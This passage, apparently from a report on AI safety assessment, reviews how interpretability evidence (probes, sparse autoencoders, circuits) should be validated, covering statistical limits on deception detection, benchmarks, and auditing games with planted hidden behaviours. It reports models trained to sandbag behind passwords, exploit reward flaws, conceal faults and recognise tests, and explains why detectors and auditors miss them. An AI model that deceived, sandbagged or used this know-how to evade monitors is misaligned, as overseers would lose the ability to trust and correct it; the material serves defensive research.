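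A detector therefore needs to be tested again on each new checkpoint. The analyst can run the same labelled examples through the old and new models, keep the old cut-off, and report the detection and false-alarm rates for both. Training a new probe on the new checkpoint then shows how much performance the old one has lost. These tests take little compute for a probe, and anyone could run them on the public checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo models.

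For SAEs, a reconstruction check like Anthropic's on the Opus 4.6 snapshots would not show whether individual features stay the same across snapshots. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries rather than snapshots, but their results show that good reconstruction reveals little about individual features. A stronger check would test whether the "deception" feature is still active on the same known cases in each snapshot.

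### Whether only the conclusion has to match

Analysts can sometimes reach the same conclusion even when retraining an SAE gives different features. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives an example from small networks that solve physics equations. SAE features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across retrained networks. For many safety claims, only the conclusion has to be reproducible, but the developer has to show that it still holds when the features change.

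Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this for single features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, recorded the change in the model's output, δ, and then did the same with the feature's match from another seed, giving δ′. The pair passed if

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

summed over a set of images. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions, so the test can detect a bad match. A simple rule predicted most results from the directions alone, but it required a decoder cosine of 0.96. If language models behave similarly, the usual 0.7 counts many features as shared that would not have the same effect.

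A claim in a safety report needs a broader test. The developer could train five SAEs from different seeds and give each to an analyst who has not seen the others' labels or results. The analysts would all answer the same question, such as whether the model was deceptive in a given set of transcripts. The set would include known cases of deception, because the analysts would also agree if all five SAEs missed it. Training five SAEs on a very large model is expensive, but a developer could start with a smaller model.

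Whether the dictionaries miss the same cases matters as much as whether they agree. Suppose five dictionaries each detect 60 of 100 known cases of deception. If their misses are independent, all five will miss only about 1% of such cases, so finding that none of their "deception" features activates is strong evidence that deception is absent. If they all miss the same 40 cases, five inactive features are no stronger evidence than one.

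## Controls and assumptions that turn a result into a supported claim

Several analysts using separately trained dictionaries can agree on a result and still overstate what it shows. For example, if a probe separates a chatbot's true answers from its false ones, its accuracy supports the claim that the model's activations carry information about whether an answer is true. A developer would need other evidence to claim that the model uses this information when it answers, or that it will answer truthfully after release.

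### From reading a property to predicting behaviour

To show that a property is readable from the model's activations, an analyst needs a probe that works on new examples and some evidence that the probe isn't responding to something else, such as answer length. To show that the model uses the property, the analyst has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did both with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google. They gave it factual statements on topics such as cities and inventors, told it to answer deceptively, and applied a published truth probe to its activations. They used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and, separately, by how strongly each one affected the gap between the model's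 scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

The team then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Much of what the probe responds to therefore has little effect on the answer. Part of the difference is due to selection, since the team chose the shared features for their effect on the output. The difference was also smaller when the team ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for those from the probe's list alone.

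Even the features the model used did not control whether it answered honestly. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True", so removing them makes it say "False" more often, whether or not the statement is true.

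Smaller models show the same gap between what probes can recover and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover three quantities from these networks, including nesting depth, but the networks relied on only one, the most recent bracket still open. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse case in image models that count objects. Patching some activations changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them, so a failed probe doesn't show that a model ignores a property.

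A claim about deployment needs tests on material that resembles real use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. If steering makes a model refuse more requests, the experiment shows that changing those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the model relies on those activations to refuse when it isn't steered, or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). To claim that the effect would hold in deployment, the analyst would have to test it on ordinary conversations and on jailbreaks that weren't used to find the steering direction. If the model can recognise tests, the analyst also needs a reason to think that it treats these prompts as real.

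Published wording often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues collected 185 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5% could sound stronger than the method allowed. Typical cases were "the model encodes X" for a result from a probe, and "the circuit" for one of several possible circuits. Language models coded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The figure falls to 47% without cases that rest only on conventional phrasing. Joshi and colleagues warn that it measures how readers might interpret the wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong. Still, an assessor who reads that a model "represents deception at layer 20" should ask whether anyone changed that layer or only read its activations.

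### What a causal claim assumes

An identification assumption, a term from economics, is a condition that must hold for a causal claim to follow from a result. For example, if patients who take a drug recover sooner than those who don't, we can credit the drug only if the two groups were equally ill to begin with. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) argues that interpretability researchers depend on such assumptions and rarely state them.

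The claim that a circuit in GPT-2 performs the name task depends on at least three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the right name, patching one route does not activate another that is normally idle, and the gap between the scores for the two names captures the behaviour the claim is about. Claims about single SAE features assume that the dictionary matches the units the model uses, which is hard to believe when another random seed gives different features.

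Researchers usually report a validation score instead, such as the share of the behaviour that a circuit keeps. The score measures the effect of their intervention, but other mechanisms could produce the same score. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched the direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They then activated a direction at right angles to it and got the same change, so the effect was not specific to the first direction.

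Lin and Liu coded ten papers on four dimensions. The ten include the paper that reported the GPT-2 name circuit and two of Anthropic's SAE studies.

| Dimension | Scores of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | 0 explicitly with a basis, 2 explicitly without one, 8 by implication |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
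| Does the paper test whether its assumptions could be false? | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does a validation score stand in for an assumption? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that kept validation and assumptions apart were both written to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

This audit is small, Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The lack of a dedicated section is also a minor criticism, since six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions somewhere. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated section in any of them, but they had only titles, publication details and abstracts, which seldom show what sections a paper has. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). The number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu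 settled disagreements.

The audit shows that influential papers can leave their assumptions unstated, but not how common this is. Stating assumptions is useful either way, because assessors can then check them. For example, an assessor who knows that a circuit claim assumes there is no inactive second route to the same output can look for one.

### Looking for explanations where there are none

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The usual analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. About 50 out of 1,000 tests at the 5% level will look significant by chance.

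Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from AI research. Probes, SAEs and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The remedy they propose is to run the same analysis on many *random or untrained models* with the same architecture, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

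where B is the number of random networks. If two of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 3/101, or about 3%.

They tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, with probes that judged whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Words like "awful" indicate the verdict, and randomised layers preserve much of that information. This control therefore separates what a model has learned to compute from what was already in its input. When the probes identified parts of speech, BERT's middle layers still beat the randomised copies. A probe that fails the test may still classify text well, but a program that reads the text could probably do the same job without access to the model's internals.

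Feature labels fail a similar test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the randomised models, even though those models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a "deception" feature reflects something the model has learned.

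An analyst can randomise the tool as well as the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, against 0.72. In one version, the SAE's directions could still move some way from their starting values, so some learning remained. Even so, an SAE's scores on these standard tests are weak evidence that its features are the right ones.

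In a *shuffled-label* control, the analyst assigns the labels "lie" and "truth" at random and retrains the probe. With 200 examples in 3,000 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, so it would score 100% on its own training examples even with random labels. Shuffling can reveal that the probe was scored on its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut. If every lie in the data is longer than every true statement, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with lying, so a probe that measures only length will pass.

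*Held-out prompts* can reveal that a probe meant to detect lies is relying on length, but new examples from the same collection are not enough. As in the training prompts, the lies will be longer than the true statements, so good performance shows only that the probe has not memorised its training examples. The analyst needs a set in which lies and true statements are equally long, or one from a different topic and format.

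*Random directions of equal size* show whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect. One of Anthropic's control directions did have the same effect in Claude Opus 4.8. Tiwari and colleagues instead removed 16 random SAE features. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, so this probably removed almost nothing. A random direction as large as the real change would have been a harder test of their result.

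*Ablation* can test whether a component is necessary, by removing it, or sufficient, by removing everything else, and the two tests can give different answers. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them holds 1. Removing either component changes nothing because the other still works, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient and looks like a complete circuit on its own. Setting either one to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both matter. Language models also have backup routes of this kind, so removing a "deception" feature may change nothing even if deception played a part. It may also change nothing because the model spreads the property over many components and the ablation removed only some of it, as Lin and Liu point out.

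*Pre-registration* guards against choices the analyst makes after seeing the results. Someone who runs 20 unrelated analyses at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false success. A plan published in advance, like Mahale's for the GPT-2 grid, lets readers see how many analyses there were. If a search finds nothing, the plan also shows that the developer did not keep raising the alarm threshold until nothing was flagged.

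### When a search finds nothing

A developer who reports that a deception detector raised no alarm is making a statistical claim, and an assessor can work out how strong it is. Suppose the detector flags none of 3,000 independent transcripts. If it flags a share p of all such transcripts in the long run, the chance of seeing no flags is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the flag rate is at most about 0.1%, or 3 divided by the number of transcripts.

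The rate of deception may be higher, because the detector misses some cases. If it catches 60% of them, the upper limit is 0.1% / 0.6, or about 0.17%. For n transcripts and a detection rate s, the limit on the rate of real cases, r, is

r ≤ 3 / (n × s)

A limit of 0.17% is about one transcript in 600. A model that handles a million conversations a day could deceive users in nearly 1,700 of them and still be consistent with the finding. Lowering the limit to one in a million with the same detector would take five million transcripts with no flags.

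The transcripts also have to be independent. If the developer produced 3,000 by running 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the limit rises from 0.17% to about 5%. At any sample size, the limit applies only to situations like those sampled, so a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass all 3,000 and still behave differently outside tests.

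The 60% detection rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because developers measure it on known cases that may not resemble real ones. Suppose the known cases came from prompts telling the model to play a dishonest salesman, and the detector responds partly to the language of acting. In real use, it might catch only 6% of cases. The same 3,000 transcripts would then be consistent with a deception rate as high as 1.7%, ten times the reported limit. If the detector catches none of the real cases, the finding sets no limit on the deception rate.

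Collecting more role-play cases would not correct the tenfold error, because it would reduce only the sampling error, which is already small. If the 60% came from 100 known cases, the true value could plausibly be 50%, which would raise the limit only from 0.17% to 0.2%.

Better cases are hard to find because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model sets out to create a false belief in order to achieve something, argue Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere can be honest in context. Smith and colleagues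 point out that a detector could catch every case of planned deception and miss the reflexes. A detector could equally catch the reflexes and miss planned deception, which is the dangerous case for a developer who has tested only on reflexes. Until better examples exist, a developer can fairly report a limit for role-played deception, or show how the limit changes as the assumed detection rate falls.

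Searches that rely on SAE features can also miss a feature because the dictionary lacks it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on it. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The data were simple and synthetic, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

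A result of zero flags can be suspicious. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest transcripts, 3,000 of them should produce about 15 false alarms, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a million. An assessor who is told of zero flags should check whether the detector was working and whether it used the same threshold as when its detection rate was measured.

Many negative findings include none of these numbers. For example, Anthropic gave no detection rate for its inspection of Opus 4.6's training snapshots, so a reader can't calculate a limit from it.

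### Whether causal standards exclude useful evidence

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand causal proof. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take the pragmatic view that interpretability methods should be judged by how well they do on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. On this view, a probe that catches lies is worth having even if nobody knows what the model does with the direction the probe reads.

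Bayes' rule supports this up to a point. The "deception" feature in the earlier example was active in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones. If the probability of deception is 10% beforehand, seeing the feature active raises it to 57%, whether or not the model uses the feature. An assessor who discarded the feature because no one had run an ablation experiment would lose useful information.

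But both rates come from one set of transcripts and may differ on another. Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a stand-in task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. Their example is probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the type of data changed. Méloux and colleagues share the pragmatic outlook, but note that a method can look useful on a benchmark and still produce spurious findings, which can go unnoticed if nobody has run it on a random network.

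The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lin and Liu would apply their rules only to papers that make causal claims, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work. The objection is a good one against a rule that admits only proven mechanisms, but it is much weaker if developers can also submit correlations, as long as they label them as correlations in the report.

How much causal evidence an assessor should demand depends on how the finding will be used. If a probe only selects transcripts for people to read, a correlation is enough, because the readers will catch the probe's mistakes. The assessor should demand much stronger causal evidence when a developer uses internal evidence to explain away bad behaviour in a test, or to vouch for the model in situations no test has covered, because the assessor then cannot rely on the model's behaviour to correct a wrong interpretation.

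Internal evidence also adds less to behavioural tests when both are prone to the same errors. If an analyst trains a probe on transcripts that an AI grader has labelled honest or deceptive, the probe will tend to reproduce the grader's errors. If both later classify a model as honest, the probe's result adds little evidence to the grader's.

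## Benchmarks and models with planted behaviours

An analyst can measure a detection rate only on cases where the correct answer is already known, which is rare for the internals of a language model. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses or the steps it really takes, so an analyst who finds a "deception" feature has no independent test to confirm it.

Researchers can instead agree on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score that should be high if a method works. Another option is for one team to train a hidden behaviour into a model and see whether another team finds it. The team that planted the behaviour knows the right answer, but only for that model.

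### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Most work on improving SAEs has judged them by how accurately they rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures to find out whether that is a good way to judge them.

The measure closest to the traditional one is loss recovered. The analyst replaces the model's activations with the SAE's rebuilt ones and records how well the model still predicts the next token:

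loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* is the error with rebuilt activations, and H₀ is the error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95.

Other measures test individual features. In sparse probing, the analyst trains a probe on only a few features, often just one, and tests whether it can identify something like a person's profession. In RAVEL, the analyst uses features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then checks whether it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. In spurious correlation removal, the analyst trains a classifier on texts in which profession and gender go together, deletes the features most closely linked to gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. In targeted probe perturbation, the analyst deletes the features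 for one profession and checks whether this harms only the probe for that profession.

Reconstruction accuracy predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. However, when Song and colleagues retrained SAEs from different seeds, Matryoshka features recurred much less reliably than TopK features. A developer who picks the SAE type with the best benchmark scores may therefore get features that a second team could not reproduce.

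The benchmark has since had an audit of its own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six measures, one of them a later addition. Chanin helped to develop the original benchmark, so the criticism comes from inside the project. Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly:

- When Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different seeds, one setting of targeted probe perturbation had a standard deviation of 23% of its mean.
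- With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as an SAE's training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.
- Chanin also generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and built a perfect SAE by hand from the true features. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's features matched the true ones.

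Both measures were among the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, so that result now rests on the other three.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeats, but it was poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Sparse probing scores can also approach their maximum before an SAE's features closely match the true ones. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on one version of the test, although the average similarity between its features and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Real activations may behave differently, and nobody can run this check on them.

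These scores can help an assessor reject a badly trained SAE. They provide little evidence about whether its "deception" feature is labelled correctly, because the tests that use labelled concepts, such as professions and languages, cover only a small fraction of the features.

### Scores for circuits and concepts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for finding circuits. The tasks were the GPT-2 name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The basic score is faithfulness:

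f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, N is the full model, C is the model with every component outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 3.0 for N, 2.4 for C and 0 for ∅, then f is 0.8.

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and compute the area between the resulting curve and a line at 1, so a perfect score is zero. A method therefore can't get the best score because of a lucky choice of circuit size, the factor that mattered most in Mahale's grid. But a developer who reports a finding still has to choose one circuit.

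On the name task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, the better gradient methods 0.03, and exact patching of every connection 0.02, where lower is better. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, which is more than four times as large, exact patching scored 0.49, while the better gradient methods scored 0.01 and 0.02. This is surprising because gradient methods are meant to approximate exact patching with less compute.

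Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a network they had trained to perform the name task with a circuit they specified, so the correct answer was known. They calculated how often each method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81 and exact patching 0.28. They suggest that exact patching scored poorly because it is slow, which limited the sample size, and because it tests each connection separately when the effects may combine. An assessor should not assume that the slowest and most direct method gives the true circuit.

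The benchmark also tests claims about where a model holds a concept. Suppose an analyst claims that certain features store whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. The analyst runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but replaces those features' values with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

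On easy science questions, the tested concept was the position of the correct choice. In Gemma-2-2B, a method that learned directions from labelled examples scored 76% on average across layers, compared with 63% for selecting from the model's plain activation values and 54% for selecting from SAE features. Across all the tasks, Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than plain activation values.

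The organisers keep a private test set to discourage tuning. For the name task, it contains names and objects absent from the public data. Outside teams have since entered their own methods. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked especially well for circuits.

Still, a high faithfulness score does not single out one circuit: all 85 perfect circuits in the small XOR network would pass.

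### When simple methods do better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with ordinary methods for detecting and steering concepts. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of public SAE features, and texts that a language model wrote with and without each concept. Most methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept.

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, each method had to make Gemma 2 models work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

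| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

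Plain prompting steered far better than any SAE feature. How well a method detected also did not predict how well it steered. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, and the probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

Word counting came within three points of the best detector without any access to the model, which is the most awkward result for interpretability. Wu and colleagues note that word counting benefits from regularities in machine-written text. A detector can therefore do very well here without using any information from the activations beyond what the text already shows.

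The benchmark results may understate how well SAEs can work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE steering comes close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, if labelled data guide the choice and naming of features. This fits the original team's suspicion that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores. But LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting, and an analyst who needs labelled data must already know which concept to look for.

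The benchmark also measures a different task from the one in most safety reports. Its steering tests add a topic to a model's answer, whereas Anthropic tried to remove Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. Prompting is a weak alternative to steering for that purpose, because a suspicious model has little reason to believe a prompt that says the situation is real.

### Searching for a planted secret

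Auditing games come closer to an assessor's job. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used in training and to hide that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know about this behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through its interface failed.

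The contrast does not isolate what interpretability contributed, because reading the training data may be enough to find a hidden objective. The game also had only one secret, and people who know it can't play again.

If every model in an auditing game has a hidden behaviour, a team that always reports one will score well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that avoided this problem by including benign models. A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting behaviours, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming deliberately.

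The blue team spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and classified all three benign models as underperformers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five benign.

The probes did better than the transcripts at signalling deception in one underperforming model across many tasks. But they also responded to the distracting habits of benign models, and the blue team could not tell which alarms to trust. The game shows that a probe can give a true alarm that investigators are unable to use, but it can't provide a general detection rate because it involved five models, one blue team and a red team that was trying to fool the blue team.

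Researchers have also tested probes on Liars' Bench, a larger collection of lies and honest replies of several types from models with public weights. Its main result, as Goyal and colleagues summarise it, is that existing detectors consistently fail on some types of lie, especially those that the transcript alone does not reveal. For example, a reader can tell from the text that a model is lying when it says Paris is in Italy, but may not be able to tell when it falsely denies having secret instructions. Assessors most need internal evidence for this second kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also found, in a study that varied access together with data and computing power, that deeper access did not always help with types of lie absent from a detector's training.

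### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent play the auditing game because people can't play it thousands of times. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including flattery, invented citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The team then trained every model to stop admitting to the behaviour, using either a weaker method that rewarded evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

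The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a judge model classified any guess as describing the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per model in each.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts and return all the replies. One made the target continue raw text without the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another made the target write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the target's reply (51.6%). None of these tools needs access to the target's activations. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

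Tools that read or changed activations helped only on easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% overall. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

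Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator agent can fail to act on what a tool reveals. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. SAE features pointed to competitive programming and the format of its inputs and outputs, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

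A tool can also lead agents to use a more effective method less. Some agents could read summaries from Petri, a program that puts a model through many prepared scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. As a result, they found an excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for the chat-only agents.

An assessor therefore needs to test a tool together with whoever will interpret its output, because the tool's score in isolation is not enough. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the team expects more capable agents to narrow the gap. Whether human experts would do better with the same tools is an open question.

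The agent gets ten guesses per run, so a run can count as successful even if nine of them are wrong. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### From a good score to a new model

A developer might report that its method found 80% of planted behaviours and found nothing wrong with the model it wants to release. The 80% figure is relevant to that model only if a real fault in it would be about as easy to find as a planted one.

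Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than faults that arise in ordinary training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a fault that developed gradually throughout training could be more diffuse. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may also be unusually good at describing it.

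Planted behaviours may also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so there was no written reasoning that might have revealed it. Their red team also chose distractions to defeat the blue team's methods. An accidental fault would not be designed to avoid detection, although a model with a plan of its own might adapt to resist it. Nobody has enough confirmed natural cases to say which effect is larger.

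Existing results show that the success rate of an audit can depend heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned them from conversations and had stronger concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If a change in training can more than halve the success rate, moving from planted to natural faults could change it by as much or more.

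More runs would not remove this uncertainty, because the 896 runs in each set-up covered only 14 behaviours in variants of a single model. Repeating a search 16 times shows how reliably the agent finds one planted flattery habit, but gives very little evidence about whether it would find an unknown fault.

Another reason for caution is that Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, using quick tests of whether the output gave useful clues, and included those models in their published results. The best example of an SAE helping comes from one of the 12. The SAE's features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to that model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat. All 12 had the weaker concealment training, and six belong to the group of 14 where tools that use activations helped most. Those models may have been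 easier, or the tools may have fitted them better, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

A developer under commercial pressure has more opportunity than a research team to tune its tool to the benchmark. The AuditBench models are public, so anyone can adjust a tool until it finds all 14 behaviours. A good score is much stronger evidence that the tool works if an outsider has added behaviours that the developer has never seen.

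### A calibration test on the assessed model

Much of the gap between a benchmark and a release decision comes from the change of model. An assessor could remove that part by planting behaviours in copies of the model under assessment. No developer appears to have published such a test for a model it was about to release, but the auditing games supply most of the design:

1. The analysts fix their tools, thresholds and working hours, and write down what will count as a detection.
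2. A separate team makes, for example, 40 copies of the model. It trains hidden behaviours into 20, using several methods, and gives the other 20 harmless habits. Every copy gets a similar amount of extra training, so that signs of retraining don't give the planted ones away.
3. A referee confirms that the planted behaviours work and that the harmless copies are harmless. Taylor and colleagues required an underperforming model to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password, and a benign one to lose no more than five.
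4. The analysts examine the copies without knowing which are which. For each, they state how likely a hidden behaviour is, what it does and what evidence supports this.
5. The referee reveals the answers and publishes detection and false-alarm rates for each method of planting. The analysts then search the real model with the same tools, thresholds and hours.

The analysts must not compare a copy with the original weights, because they could find the planted behaviour directly from the difference. When a fault arises in training, there is also no clean original for such a comparison.

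The referee also needs a rule for success that a team can't meet by guessing. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every underperforming model and no more than 50% to every benign one. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee could follow, which meant a clarity score of at least four out of seven. A similar rule would require analysts in a safety assessment to show how they reached a verdict.

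Suppose analysts detect 15 of the 20 planted behaviours and wrongly flag two of the 20 harmless copies. If the chance of a hidden fault in the real model was 10% beforehand, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 3%. If the analysts would catch only a third of natural faults, the same result lowers it only to about 8%. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate for planted behaviours could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

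A developer could narrow the remaining gap by using faults that nobody planted. Training produces many snapshots of a model, and staff sometimes find a problem in one and train it out of the next. The referee could include such a snapshot among the copies and see whether the analysts find the problem from its activations. These cases would over-represent faults that ordinary tests can catch, because staff usually found them that way. But the faults arose during training in an earlier version of the same model, unlike those in the public benchmarks.

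## The access an assessor needs

The calibration test requires retraining copies of the developer's model and reading their activations. Outside assessors can rarely do either. Most work through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. A few checks of an interpretability finding need only this interface, but most need some access to the model's internals.

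### Which checks need which access

| Check | What the assessor needs | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
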